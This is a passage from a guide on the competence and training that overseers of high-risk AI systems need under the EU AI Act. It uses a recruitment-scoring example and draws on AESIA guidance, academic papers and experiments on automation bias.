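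On paragraph 2, which covers risks, AESIA refers readers to the Act's risk management rules and asks them to cover foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. AESIA oversimplifies paragraph 3 when it says that the provider supplies oversight measures and the deployer implements them, because the Act also allows a provider to build all the measures into the system.

AESIA's treatment of the five abilities in paragraph 4 is more useful:

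- To understand the system's capacities and limits, overseers need the information that Article 13 requires the provider to supply.
- To guard against automation bias, they need training in the business process as well as in the system, because they must evaluate the output themselves.
- To interpret an output, they should be able to move from a general explanation to the particular case and see counterfactuals, such as which change in a CV would have raised its score.
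- To disregard or override an output, they need a process that gives them a real decision to make.
- To stop the system, they need a way to switch it off immediately, and the organisation needs a continuity plan so that the work can go on.

The point about the business process supports the broad reading of competence that recital 91 allows, under which a recruiter must also know how to judge a job application.

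For paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, AESIA asks organisations to write the separate check by two people into their procedures. These procedures are part of what it calls a governance model, which also includes regular risk assessments, training plans and a team that should include business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. The provider supplies guidance for running the model once the system is in use, and the deployer adapts it to its own structure.

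AESIA recommends that organisations evaluate whether people have learned from their training, and pay special attention when there is a new version of the system or its data. This is sound advice for overseers, because a company can hardly know that its overseer is competent without checking.

To counter automation bias, AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the organisation can see whether people notice. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training.

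AESIA would allow forced errors only in a test environment, because a wrong dose in live use could reach a patient. This restriction is sensible for an insulin pump, but it limits what the exercise can show. A recruiter who knows she is being tested will probably look more carefully than she does at her fiftieth application, so a good result shows that she can recognise a bad score, but not whether she would notice one in ordinary work.

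AESIA generally recommends a "human in the loop" for high-risk systems, meaning that a person approves each action before it takes effect. It prefers this even at high volumes to a "human on the loop", where the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action later, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. In either case, the system should record what it proposed and what the person did.

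AESIA's recommendation is stricter than the Act, which does not prescribe approval of every output. The draft standard also includes a category for retrospective review. For the example company, AESIA's approach would mean approving scores for about 60 applications each working day. At five minutes each, that takes five hours. If the company allows only one hour, its recruiters will be approving scores they have barely looked at. The recommendation is a good default for rejections, provided that the company gives recruiters enough time.

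The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that can help show compliance. Twenty are for the provider, 11 are for the deployer, and one, on biometric identification, is for both. Eight of the deployer's documents set out what the system must do, which suits an organisation that commissions its own software better than one that buys a finished product. The example company would get more from the other three, which cover its governance model, the level of autonomy it gives the system, and the procedure for that level. The list has no separate entry for evidence that a particular overseer is competent, probably because AESIA wrote the guide around Article 14 rather than Article 26.

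AESIA keeps the self-assessment questions for its oversight guide and other guides in a separate questionnaire, which covers the key points of the Act's obligations. The oversight guide refers readers to the relevant part. A deployer should add its own questions about staff, because a check based on Article 14 could show that the override button works without showing that anyone would be willing to press it.

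### Which sources carry most legal weight

If two of these sources conflict, a deployer should generally give priority to the one higher on this list:

1. The Act itself, as the Court of Justice interprets it.
2. Harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 is the only one so far, and it concerns providers' quality management.
3. The Commission's guidelines on requirements and obligations, once it adopts them. They will not be binding, but for Article 26(2) they will be the most authoritative guidance, because no harmonised standard covers that duty.
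4. Guidance from national authorities, such as the AESIA guide. It is not binding either, but a Spanish company has good reason to know how its own supervisor reads the law.
5. prEN 18229-3, which has no legal effect as a draft. If the Commission cites the final version, it will move up to second place for Article 14.
6. ISO/IEC 42105, which is voluntary guidance from outside the EU's system of harmonised standards.

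## Choosing overseers and defining the competence they need

Before the example company can choose an overseer, it has to decide what she will oversee. It could appoint the recruiter who sees the score and decides each case, a colleague who monitors how the system treats all 1,200 applicants a month, or both. This choice determines how many people need the competence that Article 26(2) requires and what each of them has to know.

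### Deciding cases or supervising the system

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that overseeing a decision is a different role from taking part in it. They call a person "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and "on the loop" if it runs without her but she can stop it or change the result. A company can usually tell which role someone has by asking whether applications wait for her when she is ill (in the loop) or rejections keep going out (on the loop).

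Two nearly identical screens can give a recruiter different roles, because doing nothing for a day blocks a rejection that needs her approval but lets through one that she can only veto.

Baum and Laux treat oversight as a role on the loop. They also require that the organisation has prepared the overseer to monitor the system, and that she can step in and substantially reduce its risks. On this view, a recruiter who clicks "confirm" 60 times a day is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

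Even a careful recruiter may find it hard to criticise a process she is part of. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfair scores is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

The argument is a useful warning, but it fits the Act imperfectly, and Baum and Laux do not present it as an interpretation of the Act's terms. Article 14(4) gives particular attention to over-reliance where a system advises a human decision-maker. Under the same provision, overseers should be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", and the person best placed to do that is usually the one deciding the case. Article 14(5) puts two people in the loop by requiring both to confirm certain biometric matches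 before anyone acts on them, yet recital 73 describes this as an enhanced oversight requirement.

Baum and Laux acknowledge that the answer also depends on how one describes the process. The recruiter is on the loop for the score, which the tool produces without her, but in the loop for the invitation, because nobody gets an interview unless she chooses them. They accept that one person may hold both roles and that sometimes nobody else could plausibly oversee the system. They recommend adding an independent person at another level and showing the decision-maker where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

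*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers, using a framework that came out of a 2025 research seminar. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone studies many results together and changes the system or the way people use it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can work in several layers.

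They apply the framework to a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their ratings. A hiring manager checks the audio and transcription for each applicant and ignores the rating if it looks unreliable. A technician watches how ratings shift between groups over time, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems concern fairness. Either the technician or the compliance officer can stop the system.

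The framework has four fields for describing overseers: abilities, authority, responsibility and intentions. The team that worked on the hiring case described the overseers' abilities and responsibilities but left authority and intentions blank. A deployer should complete all four, because the two that the team omitted are the easiest to take for granted. The exercise did reveal that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. So far the framework's creators have tried it only on paper, in four areas of work. Those trials show that people can fill it in, but not that doing so improves oversight.

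The example company appoints both kinds of overseer. Each recruiter oversees the scores in her own cases and can set them aside. One experienced recruiter gives up her own cases to become the lead overseer, who reviews each month's scores as a whole and can stop the tool. A lead overseer alone would not be enough, because a monthly review can improve later scores but comes too late for applicants the company has already rejected. Article 26(2) therefore applies to every recruiter who oversees scores, including the agency recruiters who help each September.

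### What to take from the instructions for use

The vendor's instructions for use are the best starting point for a list of what overseers need to know. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and the input data it expects. The company can turn each statement into a requirement for overseers. For example, if the vendor tested the tool only on CVs in English and German, overseers must recognise an application that falls outside those tests and know what to do with it.

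Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 26(3) leaves them free only to decide how to organise the oversight measures the provider specifies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that deployers need not carry out those measures, which is hard to reconcile with these provisions. A company that dropped a measure relying on that argument would be taking a considerable risk.

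The instructions may say nothing about who is fit to oversee the system. Article 26(2) still applies, so the company has to work out the necessary competence from the overseer's tasks and ask the vendor for any missing facts. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, provide 488 questions under 94 checklist items. They developed the list with a bank's compliance and software teams for providers of recruitment systems, and they have yet to evaluate it empirically. It does not cover Article 26, but a deployer could put several of its questions to a vendor:

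- How much AI literacy does someone need to understand the instructions and to oversee the system?
- What should a recruiter do with a CV from a group on which you did not test the system?
- How should she interpret two scores that are almost identical?
- In which situations should she override the system or not use it at all?
- If two people review a case, what happens when they disagree?
- After a shutdown, what happens to applications that the system has already processed?

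The vendor may not know all the answers, because many recruitment tools use a general-purpose model from another company. Punzi and colleagues find that the Act entitles vendors to only high-level information about such models. They also warn that explanations generated by these models may be unreliable, so an overseer should not accept a score just because it comes with a fluent explanation. If the vendor cannot say what a score means or on whom it tested the system, the company should not use the scores, because a better overseer will not solve that problem.

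### Four kinds of knowledge

To do what Article 14(4) describes, overseers need to know about recruitment, this particular system, statistics and error, and applicants' rights.

Knowledge of recruitment comes first because an overseer cannot recognise a bad score without her own view of the application. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that doctors who are expert in a disease are better placed to notice when a system diagnoses it wrongly. An independent view also helps against automation bias. Someone who sees a score first tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it, so a recruiter should be able to assess an application before she looks at the score.

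The overseer must know the system's limits, what its scores mean and what its controls do, including whether overriding a score also withdraws a rejection that the system has already sent. She should also check what went into the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions outputs but not inputs, although understanding the inputs can matter just as much. If the tool misreads a date and deletes five years of someone's experience, it may still score the remaining CV correctly, so checking the score alone could miss the error.

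The statistics are basic but can be surprising. A score of 70 in the example means the applicant did better than 70% of the others, so about 360 of the 1,200 applicants score above 70. Suppose 120 applicants would do the job well and 90 of them are in this top group. The group then includes three-quarters of the good applicants, but only one in four high scorers is good, and 30 good applicants are among the 840 with lower scores. If an overseer rereads 50 of those 840 at random, she will find about two good applicants on average. About one time in six she will find none, which could easily persuade her that the tool misses nobody.

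She also needs to know when a pattern is too strong to be chance. If the 60 applicants with Polish CVs were like the rest, about 18 would score below 30, but in the example more than 30 of them do. Chance alone would produce such a gap in fewer than one month in a thousand. An overseer does not need to calculate this, but she should report the gap and understand that it has more than one possible cause. The applicants may be less qualified, or the tool may read Polish badly.

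Overseers need to know enough about rights to recognise a legal problem, but they don't need to be able to solve it. For example, an overseer should know that a low score caused by a parental leave gap may be discriminatory. She should also be able to describe the tool's part in a decision, because Article 86 can entitle an applicant to an explanation from the company. EU data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Baum and Laux note that in the *SCHUFA* case the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Recruiters who always follow the score could therefore create a legal problem even though a person sends the invitations.

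### What competence can and cannot supply

Competence alone does not make oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. One is causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks this power if the stop button does not work or her employer ignores her objections. Another is epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, the risks and her options to choose well.

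An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions might have all the knowledge and power the job requires and use them to mark down the applicants he dislikes.

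Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because it overlaps with these conditions. A competent person knows what to do and can do it, so she is more likely to meet them. The table separates what competence can contribute from what a deployer must provide in other ways.

| Condition | What competence contributes | What else the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She knows how to override and stop the system | Working controls, and authority to use them |
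| Epistemic access | She can interpret the score and judge the application | Access to the CV and to honest information from the vendor |
| Self-control | She notices when her attention is slipping | A manageable workload and enough rest |
| Fitting intentions | She understands what the role is for | Motivation, and no conflicting targets |

Competence therefore contributes most to epistemic access and least to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues link Article 26(2) to epistemic access and causal power but find little in the Act that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on co-design workshops, suggests that satisfying work could encourage such intentions, although designers may not be able to stop someone with bad motives. A deployer can at least avoid choosing an overseer whose bonus depends on filling vacancies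 quickly.

The four conditions come from an argument about what effectiveness means, not from experiments, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. A company can still check these conditions before anything goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is closer to the purpose of oversight but much harder to measure in a new system.

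The company should generally choose experienced recruiters to decide cases, then teach them about the tool. Learning to judge applications takes years, much longer than the morning it may take to learn what a score means. The lead overseer's job is more statistical, so a data analyst who understands recruitment could also be a good choice.

### A competence profile for the recruitment overseer

The company can put all this on one page. The Act sets no pass marks, so the company set the ones below. Only the lead overseer has to pass the lines marked with an asterisk.

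| Knowledge | The overseer can | Article 14(4) | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Judge an application without the score | (a), (b) | Agrees with two senior recruiters on at least 17 of 20 past applications |
| Recruitment | Give her own reasons when the score and the CV conflict | (b), (d) | Gives a job-related reason for her decision in all 10 cases |
| System | Recognise applications outside the vendor's tests | (a) | Picks out every such application from a set of 30 |
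| System | Check what the tool read from a CV | Not mentioned | Finds at least 9 of 10 misread entries |
| System | Interpret a score | (c) | Explains 62 correctly, and does not prefer a 63 on the score alone |
| System | Override a score and withdraw a rejection | (d) | Does both in a test copy within five minutes, without help |
| System | Stop the tool safely* | (e) | Stops a test copy and accounts for every application |
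| Statistics | Estimate what the tool misses | (a), (c) | Works out from one month's figures how many good applicants scored low |
| Statistics | Notice an unusual pattern* | (a) | Identifies the affected group and suggests two possible causes |
| Rights | Recognise possible discrimination | (a), (d) | Refers all six problem cases in a set of 30, with at most four false alarms |
| Rights | Explain the tool's part in a decision | (c) | Writes an explanation that a layperson understands and the company's lawyer finds accurate |

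The company accepts three disagreements over the past applications because senior recruiters also disagree with each other. It accepts no mistakes over applications outside the vendor's tests because the instructions specify which ones those are. It accepts a few false alarms about discrimination because an unnecessary referral takes a lawyer ten minutes, while an applicant may lose the job if a necessary one isn't made.

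A recruiter who thinks that a score of 62 means a 62% chance of a good hire fails the line on interpreting scores. The company then knows what to teach her, and until she passes, it must assign her cases to someone who has. The lead overseer also needs a deputy who has passed every line, because the tool keeps scoring applications when the lead is on holiday.

The company should review the profile whenever the vendor changes the scoring model. It should also retest people who passed long ago, since Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. A recruiter who has followed scores for two years may have become worse at judging applications without them.

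### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5), which activeMind.legal reproduces, sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. If a stadium camera matches a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

According to recital 73, on Mishcon de Reya's page, the two people may come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The stadium's camera operator and a reviewer at an outside security firm could therefore check the biometric match.

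The word "separately" is important. If each reviewer misses one false match in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer trusts the first, both will still miss one in ten. The stadium should therefore hide each reviewer's answer until the other has finished. Even then, both may make the same mistake if two people look very alike.

The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot make that judgement for itself, because the judgement needs a basis in law. The exception is still uncomfortable, since a false match by the police can deprive someone of their liberty, a more serious harm than the missed football game that may follow a false match at a stadium.

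The example company's recruitment tool does not identify people by their faces, so the company does not need two reviewers. It could still use a second reviewer for difficult rejections.

### Small deployers and outsourced oversight

Article 26(2) has no exception for small organisations. If a ten-person firm buys the same recruitment tool and its office manager does all the hiring, she both decides every case and oversees the system. This is the combination that worries Baum and Laux.

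The firm can still add some independent checking with little effort. Every few months the owner could read 20 applications without seeing the scores, choose whom to interview, and compare the results with the manager's decisions. If the manager agrees with the tool much more often than the owner does, they should find out why. The owner might be a poor judge of applications, but the comparison gives the manager a reason to look again. The manager still needs to meet the relevant requirements of a profile like the one above. If she cannot do the statistics, the firm could pay someone to prepare and explain the figures.

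A deployer can also use overseers from outside its organisation. The Act requires overseers to be natural persons but does not require them to be employees, and recital 73 expressly allows people from different organisations to verify biometric matches. The deployer still has to ensure that these people are competent, so a contract that promises only "qualified human review" is too vague. The contract should identify the reviewers or the standard each of them must meet, let the deployer test them, and give the reviewers access to the controls they need.

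The vendor may offer to provide the overseers. Its staff will know the tool well, but they may know little about the company's vacancies, and they have an interest in finding that the tool works. An independent HR consultant has less reason to defend the scores. But a fixed fee per application would give her a reason to read quickly, so the company should pay for her time instead.

### When no one can follow the system

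An AI agent is a system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes that overseers can understand what a system is doing in real time and that someone can stop or reverse its actions. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for this, and for reasons people do not understand. A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it, and there may be no safe state to return to after an irreversible action.

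The mistakes can also be hard to notice when an overseer reviews decisions one at a time. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. The model gave large discounts when employees asked for them and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, and the machine lost money over the month. Someone who reviewed each sale separately might have approved many of the discounts.

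Suppose the example company's vendor replaces the scoring tool with an agent that reads applications, emails applicants about missing documents, arranges interviews and sends rejections. At ten actions for each of the day's 60 applications, the agent would take 600 actions a day, and reviewing them at one minute each would take ten hours. The lead overseer could look at monthly totals instead, but by then the agent might have rejected dozens of people for failing to answer an email that went to their spam folder.

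*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the work of oversight to before and after the agent acts. The overseer first writes down the rules, values and limits the agent must follow, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person. Afterwards she inspects the agent's records and improves the rules. The paper builds on the work of Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. With agents, monitoring becomes less practical, so planning, teaching and learning matter more.

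This changes the competence an overseer needs. The overseer has to state rules that an experienced colleague would know without being told, such as never to ask an applicant whether she is pregnant, and to pass every request for a disability adjustment to a person. The overseer also has to read long records of the agent's actions and recognise which rule was missing.

Baum and colleagues consider their approach arguably compatible with Article 14. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) gives that view some support. However, Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, and good rules written beforehand may not be enough. No one can foresee every case, and improving the rules later does not help an applicant the agent has already rejected. If even the most competent person available cannot oversee an agent effectively, the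 deployer cannot solve the problem by choosing a different overseer.

The company should therefore limit what the agent may do by itself. It could let the agent arrange interviews, which are easy to change, but require a recruiter to approve every rejection. The recruiter would need enough time to read the applications, so the agent would save the company less work. But she would be judging applications again, which a competent recruiter can do, instead of trying to follow 600 actions a day.

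## Training overseers, and what training achieves

A recruiter who doesn't meet part of the competence profile must learn what she lacks before the example company can assign her cases. The Act divides her training between the vendor and the company, and the vendor's duty is looser.

### Who has to provide the training

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Under paragraph 5, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and, where appropriate, add controls for those it cannot remove. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, "where appropriate", training. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

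Training therefore cannot replace fixing a defect when a fix is feasible. If the scoring tool misreads dates, the vendor should fix the error before it trains every customer's recruiters to check dates.

The vendor must also consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect deployers to have, and the setting in which they will probably use the system. A vendor that sells to ten-person firms cannot assume that each has a data analyst. If its risk assessment relies on customers noticing that scores have shifted for one group, and most have nobody who could, the remaining risk is higher than the vendor thinks.

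The words "where appropriate" leave room for a vendor to offer no course at all. A vendor that does offer one need not reach every overseer, because the paragraph refers to training for deployers. The company should settle the matter in the purchase contract, including who teaches, what material the vendor supplies and how soon it updates that material after a change to the model. (The draft European standard has a heading on training material, so vendors may supply more of it in future.)

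The company's own duty is firmer, because Article 26(2) requires its overseers to have the necessary training, whoever provides it. If the vendor offers none, the company must arrange it. Even a good vendor course would leave out some things overseers need to know, such as who in the company may withdraw a rejection, and a general Article 4 course leaves out more.

### What to teach, and in what order

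Training should begin with the tool's purpose and its known failures. For overseers, a short general introduction to AI and a longer session on the particular tool make more sense than a general course alone. A general course is cheaper, and the company can reuse it for its next tool, but it won't cover this tool's limits. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests correcting common misconceptions about AI, since many users do not realise that a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. It also recommends plain summaries of expected performance, because few people can interpret a benchmark score. For the example tool, the summary might be that it scores 25 of every 100 good applicants below 70.

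Overseers then need to learn to read the outputs. A lecture is enough to explain what a score means, but an exercise, though it takes longer, can also show whether a recruiter uses that knowledge when choosing between people. The trainer could give her two applications with almost identical scores and ask which applicant she would interview, and why.

The longest part of the training should be practice on cases, with feedback. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a July 2026 article, describes a model for this, a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then worked in a web application with a built-in chatbot. Practice takes more work to prepare than a lecture because someone has to prepare cases and agree on the answers. A mixture of invented cases and past applications is best, because invented cases have certain answers and past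 applications are as untidy as the ones recruiters will meet. Feedback should come straight after each case, while the recruiter still remembers her reasons.

Recruiters need this practice more than people in many other jobs because their ordinary work gives them little feedback. They almost never learn how a rejected applicant would have done.

Once overseers can tell when to override or stop the tool, each should practise doing both in a test copy, because people who have only watched a five-minute demonstration may hesitate or press the wrong button. Anyone who can stop the tool should also practise notifying people outside the company. Under Article 26(5), as given on the European Commission's page, a deployer that has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor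 and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, before anyone else.

Overseers need refresher training, although a single course is cheapest and may be enough for a simple tool that never changes. Regular sessions help people who have forgotten things or begun to follow the score out of habit. Sessions after a change to the system matter more, because a new model can make new mistakes that recruiters may miss if they have learned to look for the old ones. The trainer should replace the practice cases each time.

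### Knowing about errors and catching them

Training can improve what overseers know about AI, what they do when the AI is wrong, or both. Applicants benefit only if the training changes what overseers do.

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

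Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice contained no errors, it was right in about 62% of the cases with errors.

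Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune. But the trial cannot show that the course failed, because every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, on an earlier trial with 60 physicians, also cannot measure the effect of training, because it tests whether access to a language model helps people who have already been trained.

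Other experiments do compare people with and without a lesson. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They rated their ability to recognise AI persuasion at 5.53, compared with 5.42 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company that tested only general literacy would have judged the lesson a success without learning that it had no clear effect on this rating.

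Warning people that an AI can make mistakes is the simplest form of training. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians and to sort 60 images of tissue by which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each image and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mix of colours. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten images.

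| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors with the message | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 (same people) | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | About 17% | About 30% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, only the message about wrong recommendations was clearly better than no message, and only in the later part of the task. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. People who worked without AI in the third experiment misclassified only 4% of the same images.

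The warning did have some effect after Vicente and Matute switched the AI off. People who had seen the warning then made errors on 15% of such images, compared with 24% for people who had not, so they had absorbed less of the AI's bias. This helps, but only a little for a recruiter who has the scores in front of her all day.

Knowing how often a system fails may not help much either. In the first experiment, the group that received no message made the most errors, even though its estimate of the AI's error rate (22%) was the closest to the true rate (17%). Participants in this group had noticed that the AI made mistakes but still followed it on the images where it was wrong.

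In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the Act's wording on awareness of automation bias as only a duty to tell overseers that the bias exists. The experiments on warnings give deployers little reason to consider such a notice sufficient.

A short lesson can even do harm, by leading people to reject correct advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT (the control group) or a longer text on how it works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong. Those who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group,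 a difference that was not statistically significant. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a significant difference.

Overall, the students with the longer text correctly accepted or rejected recommendations 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. They still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The sample was tiny, and the extra reading took less than four minutes. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, so the result doesn't show that reading never helps.

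The balance between the two kinds of mistake depends on how often a system is wrong. If the example tool gave a wrong score to six of the day's 60 applications, and the students' results carried over to recruiters, the lesson would help recruiters catch about one more wrong score every two days. But they would also reject nearly ten more sound scores every day.

Rejecting a sound score is not always harmful in recruitment, because the recruiter can still reach the right decision from the application. The main loss is time. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that people who correct a system too much may serve the purpose of oversight better than people who correct it too little, but they add that systematic overcorrection would itself be a bias. A recruiter who distrusts every score gains nothing from the tool, and her own prejudices go unchecked.

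Longer lessons with practice look more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, then had pupils practise judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

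Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Pupils' self-reported attitudes and thinking habits did not predict their behaviour or their marks, which is a good reason not to base the evaluation of a course on self-reports.

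Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also lost 27 workshop pupils who were absent on the day of the test. Because the workshop combined explanation with practice, the study cannot show which helped.

The best evidence for giving feedback comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 21% of the time if it was always wrong and 67% of the time if it was always right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, so experience with the assistant alone taught them nothing useful about how far to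 trust it.

This strongly supports giving recruiters feedback. However, people in the experiments learned how far to trust an assistant overall, whereas an overseer has to recognise the particular case in which a usually reliable tool is wrong. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right four times could then persuade people to accept a false answer. Practising with a tool that is nearly always right could therefore make recruiters worse at overseeing it. Practice cases need to include enough wrong scores for recruiters to learn to recognise them, and enough sound scores to keep recruiters from rejecting everything.

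None of these experiments trained recruiters, and most used students or people doing unfamiliar tasks. They also provide little evidence of how long any benefit lasts. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before their test, while Puppart and Aru, and Vicente and Matute, tested people straight after the lesson or warning. This research therefore doesn't support training overseers once and assuming that they remain competent for years.

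### Green's objection and the case for redesigning the role

Some critics doubt that any course could prepare people for this job. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that the evidence does not show that people can perform the oversight that policies ask of them. He adds that if they cannot, requiring oversight can make matters worse, because an organisation can justify a flawed system by pointing to the person overseeing it. That person may also be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

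Green proposes replacing reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. A public agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and evaluate it, and the public or its representatives would then review and approve the proposal.

Research on hiring lends the objection some support, since human reviewers in one experiment passed on the AI's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the experiment, by Wilson and colleagues, in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI that preferred some racial groups. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that people screening without AI selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

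Vicente and Matute's third experiment also suggests that a warning is not always enough. Over all 60 images, people who had the AI and a warning made nearly four errors on average, while people who worked alone made about two, so the warned group would probably have done better without the AI.

The Act does not rely on human oversight alone, since Article 9(5) also requires providers to deal with risks through design where they can. But this requirement does not help much when a system reaches the deployer with design flaws, and the overseer matters most in those cases.

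Other researchers accept much of Green's evidence but conclude that organisations should redesign the overseer's job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. It calls for overseers who know they may override the system, have trained on cases where it was wrong, can see its confidence and limits when they decide, and can override it without damaging their careers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* likewise argues that researchers have neglected the design of the overseer's work. It distinguishes experts in the subject, such as experienced recruiters, from oversight experts trained to detect AI failures. An organisation that appoints both does not have to train one person in both areas.

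The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion labelled as AI-generated when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An employer may struggle to change its recruiters' attitudes, but it can ask the vendor to make overriding a score as quick as accepting it.

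Better screens alone may not help overseers catch the AI's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice, from a single overall recommendation to one with explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The share of appropriate decisions about whether to follow the AI rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Nearly all the improvement came from participants following correct advice more often, with no detectable increase in how often they overrode wrong advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. A high number of overrides is therefore poor evidence that overseers are doing their job well.

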